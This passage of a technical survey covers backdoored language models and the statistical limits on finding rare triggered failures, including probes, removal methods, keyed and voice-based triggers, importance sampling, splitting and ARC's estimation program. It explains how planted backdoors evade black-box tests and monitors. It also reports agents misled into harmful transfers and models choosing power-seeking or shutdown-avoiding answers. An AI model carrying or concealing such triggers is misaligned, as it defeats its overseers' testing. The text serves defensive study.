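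### Recognising the trigger when it fires

A monitor that watches a model in use doesn't need to find the trigger in advance, because the trigger arrives in the input. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built such monitors for sleeper-agent models using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99 per cent. This means that the probe scores a random case of imminent misbehaviour higher than a random normal case more than 99 times in 100. Some of the probes worked even though the examples used to build them contained no trace of the trigger.

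Such a monitor is more useful when the trigger is common. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt it catches. With the year trigger, the same monitor would flag 1 per cent of prompts on 31 December 2023 and 99 per cent the next day, so the change would be obvious.

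Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor won't have. This limitation is serious before release, but less so for a monitor that runs during deployment. Such a monitor must block the response before it causes harm, and an attacker who knows about the probe may be able to train the backdoor to evade it.

### Removing the behaviour

The part of a model that responds most reliably to a trigger may not be the part that produces the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied this in models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, to look for features that respond to the triggers.

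At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best detectors for the French and German triggers were equally accurate. But artificially activating a French feature caused up to 95 per cent of ordinary English prompts to continue in French, while the same method produced German at most 7 per cent of the time. Switching off the selected features lowered the rate of triggered switching by up to 38 percentage points for French but only 2 for German. A developer who deleted the best detector might therefore lose a way to detect the trigger without removing the backdoor.

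Other methods try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-step procedure on Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent with tools such as email and banking. The defender first installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

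Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. Around 15 per cent survived intact and 10 per cent in part. In another 19 per cent, the original trigger set off the defender's backdoor instead. The second step, in which Huang and colleagues trained the model to carry on with the user's task, removed almost all the backdoors that had survived the first. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs.

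They also tried training the model to acknowledge the defender's trigger and then decline the malicious action. The model still recognised that trigger every time but almost never acted on it. However, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in only 14 of these 18 runs. The procedure can also miss backdoors when an attacker plants several. When Huang and colleagues planted up to four in each model and trained against one of them, the success rate fell below 5 per cent for 52 of the 60 other backdoors they checked.

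*Backdoor Collapse* (2026) uses a similar approach and reports an average attack success rate of 4.41 per cent after treatment, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. That average could mean that every backdoor still works about once in 23 tries, or that about one backdoor in 23 survived intact.

Li, Han and colleagues instead search for strings that act like triggers and disable the neurons that respond to them. Changing 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons cut attack success by more than 95 per cent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also mentions latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad prompts. This improved trigger removal in the models tested.

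These methods have worked much better than the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* did. But the researchers could measure this only because they knew the trigger and could test it again afterwards. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can apply the same methods but can't check whether they worked, or whether the model had a backdoor at all.

### Triggers that no single prompt contains

*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a writing style or a grammatical pattern rather than a particular string, and others that activate only when several separate phrases appear together. If each of two phrases turns up independently in one prompt in 1,000, both appear in only one prompt in a million. A tester who tries likely phrases one at a time would never see the failure.

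An attacker can also spread the phrases over several messages, so that no single message contains the whole trigger. *Lethe* cites such an attack on chat models. A test suite of single questions would then give an unsafe share of zero. To measure the real share, the tester must treat the whole conversation as the input, which makes the input space vastly larger.

The trigger can be a person's voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, fine-tuned speech-recognition models to produce a false transcript when the actor Judi Dench was speaking. They used two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech. On new recordings of her, the backdoor worked 90.2 per cent of the time in Whisper-medium and 97.0 per cent in Parakeet. It misfired on 1.7 per cent of other speakers' recordings in Whisper-medium and on none in Parakeet.

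When a particular speaker triggers the backdoor, the same sentence is safe from one person and unsafe from another, so no set of sentences describes the unsafe region. An auditor who reads only transcripts cannot tell which recordings should have triggered the backdoor. The overall share of unsafe recordings also does not show how unevenly the risk is spread. If a service has 10,000 equally active users and one of them is the target, a backdoor that works 97 per cent of the time affects about 0.01 per cent of all recordings but nearly all of the target's.

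Krčo and colleagues also trained models to add a malicious instruction to the target's transcripts. When they passed these transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank, the agents made the harmful transfer in up to 87.5 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice made it fire less often, but an attacker who expected this defence could get around it.

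Krčo and colleagues also cite work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model. Suppose an attacker releases a model $f$ that behaves safely on every input, and a customer's training turns it into a model $f'$ that does not. The unsafe region of $f$ is empty, so even testing every input would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have to fine-tune the model as a customer might and then test the result.

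## What tests and estimates can show about a failure nobody has seen

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from a stated distribution, sends them to a model and sees no failures. If the model fails on a share $p$ of that distribution, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03 per cent, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million.

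The rule holds for any model, however complicated, because it uses only the number of tests. But it applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. If the model with the year backdoor passes every test throughout 2023, the rule gives a correct limit on its failure rate for that year, but that limit doesn't apply to the next year.

### A trigger that is rare in testing and common in use

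Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be when a trigger appears less often in testing than in deployment. This can happen without an attacker, such as when a company tests a self-driving car on very few snowy roads and then sells it to someone who drives in snow every day.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the trigger's share of test inputs and $\delta$ its share of deployment inputs. Let $L$ be the amount by which the trigger raises the model's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester wants to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss over deployment inputs. A passive tester draws $m$ inputs from the test distribution and takes what comes. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that differs from it only when the trigger is present, and proves that any method of estimation has an expected error of at least

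$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

on one of the two.

The proof uses the case where none of the $m$ test inputs contains the trigger, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The two models then give identical answers, so the tester cannot tell them apart. Their deployment risks differ by at least $\delta L$, so any estimate the tester reports will be off by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them.

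Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs and in half of all deployment inputs. The model fails whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise, so $L = 1$.

| Tests | Chance of meeting the trigger | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.124 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.113 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.046 |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.006 |

In 10,000 tests, the tester will almost certainly see no failures. The true deployment risk is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the other. A tester who reports 0.25 is off by 0.25 in either case, and any other estimate has a larger error for one of the models. Srivastava's bound is about half this figure because its proof is loose by a factor of two.

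The rule of three again correctly puts the failure rate on test inputs below 0.03 per cent. The real rate on such inputs is 0.0001 per cent, but the rate in deployment is 50 per cent.

### Testers who choose their own inputs

An adaptive tester can choose each input based on earlier answers and can go outside the test distribution. This is often a great advantage, since a tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow on the first day.

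To find a limit that applies to adaptive testers as well, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random. A hash function, drawn at random and unknown to the tester, gives every input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below $\varepsilon$ are the triggers. Whatever the tester has learned from earlier queries, a new input is a trigger with probability exactly $\varepsilon$. The chance of finding one in $m$ queries is therefore at most $m\varepsilon$, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

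$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With 10,000 tests and a trigger share of one in a million, this is about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, 500,000 times smaller than the passive bound.

The bound is so small because users are as unlikely as testers to hit a randomly scattered trigger by chance. If deployment inputs are chosen without regard to the hash, one in a million contains a trigger, on average over the possible hash functions. Testing and deployment then have the same expected share of triggers, so there is almost no risk for the tester to miss. Half of all deployment inputs would contain a trigger only if somebody chose them knowing where the triggers are.

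Srivastava represents this knowledge with a trapdoor one-way function $f$. Anyone who has $f$ can compute it, but only the holder of a secret, the trapdoor, can invert it. The model reads its input as two strings, $x$ and $\pi$, and misbehaves when $f(\pi) = x$. If each string has $n$ bits, a random pair matches with probability $2^{-n}$. The holder of the trapdoor can compute a matching $\pi$ for any $x$, so every input in deployment can be a trigger. No efficient tester who only sends queries can distinguish this model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

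The proof also requires that the tester cannot compute $f$. Otherwise the tester could pick any $\pi$, compute $x = f(\pi)$ and set off the failure on the first try by sending the pair. Someone who extracted $f$ from the model's weights could do this, so the result covers only black-box tests. The signature backdoor is harder to expose, because knowing how it checks a tag does not help anyone produce a valid one.

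A large gap between testing and deployment can come from an ordinary difference that the tester overlooked, which a more imaginative tester can catch. It can also come from a secret that the tester cannot work out, in which case neither more imagination nor more queries will help.

Srivastava also considers a tester who has a probe that recognises the trigger from the model's internal activity. This tester can estimate the deployment risk from a manageable number of samples, but only if they have inputs from deployment and know the probe's error rates.

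### Importance sampling

With a budget of a million tests, sampling cannot distinguish a failure rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, since both almost certainly produce no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task of doing better low probability estimation. They take a model $M$, an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a formal check $C$ that returns 1 for a forbidden output, and ask for an efficient estimate of

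$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

when it is too small to measure by sampling.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each input. If $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the original distribution, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right].$$

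Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt begins with a certain token, which happens in one prompt in a million. The tester generates 1,000 prompts and puts that token first in half of them. About 500 fail, each with a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$, and the average over all 1,000 is $10^{-6}$. This method needs far fewer prompts than random sampling, but the tester had to know which token to favour.

Wu and Hilton use gradients to find inputs that favour the forbidden output. One method raises the probability of each token according to how much it tends to favour that output. Another takes a random walk through whole prompts, guided by a version of the search that finds jailbreak suffixes, so it can also find combinations of tokens.

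The tests of these methods used transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare output was a particular next token, which the model ranked first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. The true rates were measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, while each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Both kinds of importance sampling did much better than ordinary sampling. The random walk did slightly better than the other kind on the larger models, where tokens interact more.

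These methods estimate the rate of a failure by finding examples of it, so they have the same limits as any search. When only an exact-match trigger causes the failure, the samples contain no examples of it and the estimate is zero.

In April 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its prompts. For each query, the method estimates how often the model would answer harmfully. It creates an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, derived from the average difference between safe and unsafe examples. It then samples answers from this version and weights each by how likely the original model was to write it. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about $10^{-4}$.

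Testers can find out how a model handles a known query with much less compute by sampling answers from an unsafe version of the model and weighting them by the original model's probabilities, but this would not uncover a backdoor. Even if the unsafe version happened to produce the backdoor's behaviour, the weighting would multiply that answer by the probability that the original model gives it for the same query. Without the trigger, that probability is the same as for a clean model.

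### Splitting a rare event into levels

Multilevel splitting estimates very small probabilities by dividing one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score $s$ that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Webb and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers in 2019.

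1. The tester draws 1,000 random inputs and scores each one.
2. They set a threshold that the best 100 pass, and discard the other 900.
3. They copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, then make random changes to each copy, keeping only changes that leave its score above the threshold.
4. They repeat this with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches an actual failure.

If the thresholds are $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, where $L_K$ marks failure, the estimate is the product of the shares that passed each level:

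$$\Pr[s \geq L_K] = \Pr[s \geq L_1]\,\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr[s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1}].$$

If one input in ten passes each level, nine levels reach a probability of $10^{-9}$. The tester handles only 1,000 inputs per level, plus the random changes.

The method could even estimate the probability of triggering the ten-token backdoor if the score rose with each correct token. Suppose the score counts how many tokens, starting from the first, are correct. Each level then has a pass rate of 1 in 50,000. With 5 million draws per level, about 100 would pass, enough to estimate each rate to within about 10 per cent. After ten levels and 50 million draws, the tester would have an estimate of $10^{-47}$ that is typically off by about a third.

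A backdoor that requires an exact match gives no score for partial matches, so splitting has no intermediate thresholds to use. The only step is from no match to a complete match, and its probability is still the original $10^{-47}$. If the score varies for reasons unrelated to the trigger, the method will move towards irrelevant inputs. Some learned triggers respond to fragments, and splitting has a better chance with those.

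### Estimates from a model's activations

Other methods try to estimate a failure rate without finding a failing input. Just before a language model chooses its next token, it computes a long list of numbers, called its final activations, which the last layer turns into a score for every token. Wu and Hilton collect these activations for 65,536 random inputs and split each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. They combine every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and calculate the share that would produce the forbidden token.

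The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In the experiments it beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because in some cases every search must fail. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for how often that hash appears.

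In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu fit a smooth distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then ran multilevel splitting on activations instead of text. The score is the gap between the forbidden token and its strongest competitor. Activations are continuous, so the score can rise gradually and the procedure can take small steps.

Their method was usually less biased than the recombination method. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly as accurate on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate, which an auditor worried about catastrophe may prefer.

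Parulekar and Liu also found a weakness in the earlier comparison. The importance samplers often found no failures for the rarest tokens and returned estimates of zero, which the original accuracy measure could not handle. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester facing an unknown failure would not have. Parulekar and Liu introduce an accuracy measure that accepts zeros without this adjustment.

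The gradual score does not solve the problem of an exact-match trigger. Both activation methods use only the activations of sampled inputs and the model's last layer. Suppose an attacker builds a keyed backdoor into the earlier layers and changes nothing else. The sampled inputs contain no valid key, so their activations stay the same. The estimate is therefore the same for the clean and backdoored models, apart from random variation. It measures how close ordinary inputs come to producing the forbidden output, which the backdoor does not change.

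### Forecasts from the most dangerous queries

A model that passes a small test may still fail when millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 tries looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is above zero and can be compared with those of other queries.

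Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. It serves as a forecast of the worst query in a deployment of $n$ queries. To estimate it for an $n$ far larger than the test, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. This is how the tail of a Gumbel distribution behaves. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, which amounts to assuming that

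$$-\ln Q(n) = A\,n^{-k}$$

for constants $A$ and $k$. The formula has the same shape as the one that Hughes and colleagues fitted to repeated jailbreak attempts, but it describes the most dangerous query instead of the fraction of requests broken.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again for each further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer therefore has a warning before any test query becomes dangerous.

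The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to obtain instructions. Jones and colleagues then made forecasts from small samples and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the misuse risk at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst query were that close 72 per cent of the time.

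The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts tended to err on the side of caution, and only 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries was too low 72 per cent of the time.

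Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by only 0.05 on average, but a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

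All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they can miss a keyed backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds the signature backdoor to the model before the test. None of the 900 queries will contain a valid tag, so the elicitation probabilities, the fitted line and the forecast will all stay the same. In the example above, the developer would still expect the worst query in 100,000 to succeed about once in 60 tries, but the holder of the key could succeed every time with any query.

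The forecast is still correct for the 100,000 queries it describes, as long as none of them comes from the key holder. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and leave such shifts to later work.

A rare trigger can also make the forecast wrong even when the two distributions agree. Suppose one ordinary query in a million contains a trigger that always works. A test of 900 queries will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, while a deployment of a billion queries will include about 1,000 that contain it. These queries form a separate cluster with elicitation probabilities near 1. When the test misses them, the line through its ten highest scores describes only the smooth tail of the other queries, so the forecast leaves out the cluster.

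### Estimates from a model's structure

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to estimate rare failures by analysing how a model computes its answers. Its 2024 paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the limits of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. The paper treats a red team's method as a distribution over inputs. Even if the team finds nothing, its method has some small probability of producing an input that makes the model fail, and a developer who could estimate that probability could train the model to reduce it.

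*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To test it directly, someone would have to forge news from 2032 that convinces the model. With a good estimator, they could instead randomise the details they cannot guess, such as the president's name. They would not need to know which versions would convince the model, as long as a few would.

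The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how structure could make such an estimate possible. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the three are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

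Measuring this by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ inputs. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

The shortcut of multiplying the three rates works only if the conditions are independent, and a backdoor can link them. Suppose a trigger that appears in one input in a trillion makes all three conditions true at once. The real probability is then about $10^{-12}$, a million times the estimate, even though the three separate rates have hardly changed. An accurate estimate therefore requires finding the mechanism that links the conditions.

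The 2024 post gives a small example of how an estimator can miss such a link. A network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$ that looks random, and the second layer computes $h(x)$ again and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time treats the two results as separate coin tosses and estimates that they agree half the time. To get the right answer, it has to account for the fact that both layers perform the same computation.

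### The matching sampling principle

The centre's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimator that uses a model's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. The formal version concerns a model $M_\theta(c,x)$ with parameters $\theta$, whose input consists of a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, each a random string of bits. The model's output can include a catastrophe detector's result, and averaging that result over $x$ gives the probability of a catastrophe in context $c$.

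The estimator $G$ receives the parameters, the context, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an explanation $\pi$ of the model's structure. The explanation is a formal object for a computer to use, and people may not be able to read it. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the parameters has an explanation roughly no longer than the parameters themselves, such that for every $\varepsilon$

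$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the error expected from sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs per context, and the estimator may take about as long as running the model on those inputs would. The context is included to prevent cheating. If a model had only one average to estimate, its explanation could simply contain the answer.

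The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term the centre has not formally defined. Roughly, this means it must deduce its estimate from the model's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the estimator checks 100 of the $2^n$ inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would report an average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would report $100/2^n$ because it has no structural evidence that the other inputs also give 1.

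An estimator that only matches sampling could still miss rare failures. If a failure has probability $p$ in every context and the estimator has time for $N$ runs, the formula allows a squared error of about $p/N$. An estimator that always answered zero would have a squared error of $p^2$, which is within the limit whenever $p$ is below about $1/N$. With a million runs, it could report a failure rate of $10^{-18}$ as zero and still satisfy the formula. The centre expects that an estimator which matches sampling on every model would do far better than sampling on trained models, because they have so much structure, but the formal principle does not guarantee this.

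In 2025 the centre reported progress on three simple problems. The first was to estimate how much of a sphere lies on the specified side of every plane in a set of randomly chosen planes through the sphere's centre. The centre's algorithm for this competes with sampling in theory and in practice. For networks of several layers with random weights, it had an algorithm that competed with sampling in experiments, and a sketch of a proof. For very wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, it had a partial solution. These are mathematical advances, but a trained language model has far more structure than any of these networks. In the 2024 experiments on small trained transformers, importance sampling performed best.

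### Inputs the estimator was not given

The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in its 2024 post that its estimates might be "highly uninformative" about how often a model will fail in practice if deployment inputs differ from the chosen distribution. It suggested widening the distribution, either by adding noise to training inputs or by generating inputs the way a red team generates prompts. Neither method is sure to help if the model is set to fail on a particular input that the testers do not know about or cannot create. The center hopes to understand future inputs as well as the model does, which it describes as a closely related unsolved problem.

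A criticism from August 2026 is that the formal principle leaves out the adversary. The 2025 post begins with a training scheme in which one process searches for a distribution $D$ of inputs likely to cause a catastrophe, while another trains the model to behave well on $D$. The principle doesn't use $D$ and instead draws $c$ and $x$ uniformly at random. On this view, any guarantee would cover random inputs but not inputs chosen by an attacker who knows more about deployment than the tester does.

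A principle stated for uniformly random inputs can also cover realistic ones. The post's footnotes explain that a program that turns random bits into realistic inputs can count as the first part of the model. For example, to study a classifier of animal pictures, researchers can attach a generator that makes such pictures from noise. The principle could cover a distribution found by an adversarial search in the same way. But somebody still has to choose the generator, and one built without knowledge of a ten-token trigger will almost never produce that trigger.

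The criticism is stronger when nobody can run the generator. According to the footnotes, $D$ should also be flexible enough to include distributions that no computer can feasibly sample from, such as inputs that contain the solution to an unsolved factoring problem. A generator attached to the model must be a runnable program, so it cannot supply these. The formal principle does not include indirect descriptions of such distributions, but Hilton suggests that one might describe them that way, for example as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, and that an estimator might be able to work from the description.

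The August criticism also treats one footnote as an admission that the method cannot handle an attacker's secret signal. But the footnote calls accuracy in every context "too much to ask for" because a context could contain an arbitrary computer program, and an explanation written without knowledge of the context could not describe how that program works. That reason doesn't apply to a backdoor in the model's own parameters, because the explanation is allowed to describe those. Even so, the estimate could be badly wrong in one rare context that an attacker picks, because the principle limits only the average error over random contexts.

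Detecting a planted backdoor therefore depends heavily on where the explanation comes from. Hilton accepts that an estimator may not be able to detect a backdoor efficiently and may need someone to point it out. The Alignment Research Center proposes building the explanation during training, with a second process that follows each step and takes about as long as the training itself. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents could in principle use this method, because the developer ran the training and the second process could record how the trigger arose. The bank that bought its loan classifier from a dishonest company could not, because the company ran the training and would also have to supply the explanation.

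## Average-case and worst-case safety claims

A developer who tests a model or estimates its failure rate usually wants to support a claim that it is safe. The claim could take any of these forms:

1. An average-case claim, $\mu(U) \leq p$. When inputs come from the distribution $\mu$, the model fails on at most a share $p$ of them.
2. A repeated-use claim, $1-(1-p)^n \leq q$. Over $n$ independent uses, the chance of even one failure is at most $q$.
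3. A worst-case claim, $U \cap S = \varnothing$. The model fails on no input in the set $S$.
4. A bounded-attacker claim, $\Pr[A(k) \in U] \leq \varepsilon$ for every attacker $A$ with budget $t$. Nobody who has that much time or money, and who knows $k$, has more than a chance $\varepsilon$ of finding an input on which the model fails.

The repeated-use claim follows from the average-case claim, but it depends heavily on the number of uses. With a failure rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1 per cent over a million uses and 63 per cent over a billion.

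### Which claims imply which

The worst-case claim, that a model fails on no input in $S$, is the strongest. If it holds, the model's unsafe share is zero under every distribution over inputs in $S$, and an attacker limited to $S$ cannot find a failure, whatever their knowledge or resources.

A bounded-attacker claim implies an average-case claim if the attacker can draw inputs from $\mu$ within its resource limits. The attacker could draw a single input and submit it. This succeeds with probability $\mu(U)$, so $\mu(U)$ can be at most $\varepsilon$. The limit is tighter if the attacker can try many inputs and keep one that fails. For example, if no attacker with a million tries has more than a 1 per cent chance of success, the failure rate is at most about one in 100 million.

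The reverse implications fail. The model with the ten-token backdoor has an unsafe share of about $10^{-47}$, but anyone who knows the phrase can make it fail. The signature backdoor shows that a bounded-attacker claim can be true when the worst-case claim is false. Every input has a triggered version nearby, but no efficient attacker can find one without the signing key. If the attacker's knowledge $k$ includes the key, the bounded-attacker claim is also false for the same model.

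An average-case claim implies a worst-case claim when every input in $S$ has a probability greater than $p$, because a single failure would then push the share above $p$. Marzari and colleagues checked a tiny network with 10,201 possible inputs, so a proven violation rate below 1 in 10,201 would mean no violations. For prompts of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the rate would have to be below about $10^{-470}$ to rule out every violation.

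### The argument against relying on a share

The argument that a small unsafe share gives no protection against planted failures has three premises:

1. A small share limits the risk only if inputs arrive roughly as the measure assumes.
2. A person who knows the trigger chooses their own inputs.
3. Whoever plants a trigger can make the unsafe region smaller without making it less harmful.

Therefore, unless the unsafe share of input space is zero, its size does not limit the risk from someone who knows a trigger. Most models with small unsafe shares may still be safe, but the share cannot be used to identify the dangerous ones.

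### How far an attacker can concentrate inputs

The first premise says "roughly", and a short calculation shows how much departure from the measure is tolerable. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs that an attacker brings about. Suppose no attacker can make any input more than $K$ times as likely as the measure does, so that $P(x) \leq K\mu(x)$ for every $x$. Then

$$P(U) = \sum_{x \in U} P(x) \leq K \sum_{x \in U} \mu(x) = K\mu(U).$$

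If an attacker cannot make any input more than $K$ times as likely as it was when the unsafe share was measured, the risk is at most $K$ times that share. This condition is also necessary for the bound to hold wherever the unsafe region lies, because an attacker who could exceed $K$ on some input would break the bound for a model that fails on exactly that input.

With $K = 1{,}000$ and a share of $10^{-9}$, the chance of failure is at most one in a million per input and at most 0.1 per cent over a thousand inputs.

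An attacker has this much power if they can pick one of 1,000 inputs drawn at random from $\mu$. They can pick $x$ only if it is among the 1,000, which has a probability of at most $1{,}000\,\mu(x)$. For example, an attacker might be able to choose which of 1,000 random sensor readings a rocket controller acts on, but not alter the readings. The bound would hold even if they knew exactly where the unsafe region was.

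Suppose the unsafe share of $10^{-9}$ consists of prompts that open with a planted phrase, which one ordinary prompt in a billion does. The person who planted the phrase types it every time, which makes such prompts a billion times as likely as usual. $K$ is therefore at least $10^9$, and the bound on the risk is at least $10^9 \times 10^{-9} = 1$, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A longer phrase would not help the developer. If it reduced the share to $10^{-47}$, typing it every time would raise $K$ to at least $10^{47}$, and the bound would still be at least 1.

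### Where the premises could fail

Someone who knows a trigger may be unable to use it. They might not have an account, or the trigger might have to appear in a part of the prompt that only the company writes. The company could also randomly paraphrase every prompt before the model reads it. A trigger of ten random tokens would probably not survive this, so the attacker could no longer concentrate inputs on it. A topic used as a trigger would survive, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

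The argument also applies in some cases where nobody chooses the inputs. The year backdoor's trigger had probability zero in the 2023 tests, so no finite $K$ relates those tests to use in 2024.

The third premise is true of exact-match triggers that someone builds deliberately. It is less certain for triggers that a model learns from examples, since some models also respond to fragments of the trigger, and a narrower trigger takes more careful training. Shrinking the region also has a drawback unless the attacker plans to enter the trigger themselves. An attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor needs a trigger that is common in deployment, although it can still be absent from tests.

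### Failures that must not happen even once

Some failures are so harmful that a developer might want a worst-case claim even without an attacker. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano judges a learning system separately on the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs, so a high average reward cannot make up for a catastrophe.

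Suppose a judge can recognise a catastrophe from a record of what the system observed and did. In principle, the developer could run the system in every possible environment, add each catastrophic record to the training data with a reward of $-1$, and repeat until no catastrophes occurred. This search takes exponential time. Christiano proposes replacing it with an adversary, a second AI that plays the environment and tries to cause a catastrophe, but warns that this has serious problems and will not work on its own. It would probably leave a planted backdoor in place, as the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* did.

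The approach assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe in every environment. A comment on *Learning with catastrophes* points out that this cannot be true if the judge looks only at outcomes. An environment could produce a catastrophe whatever the system did, so the worst-case claim has to be about the system's decisions.

### The case for tolerating rare failures

Worst-case training can be needlessly conservative when nobody is choosing the inputs. Robey and colleagues show this for a classifier that sorts points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, where each point may be moved a distance of up to $\epsilon$ before the classifier sees it. Requiring the classifier to be right under every such disturbance adds error that does not vanish as $d$ grows, but if it may be wrong under a fixed positive fraction $\rho$ of them, however small, the added error shrinks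 at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

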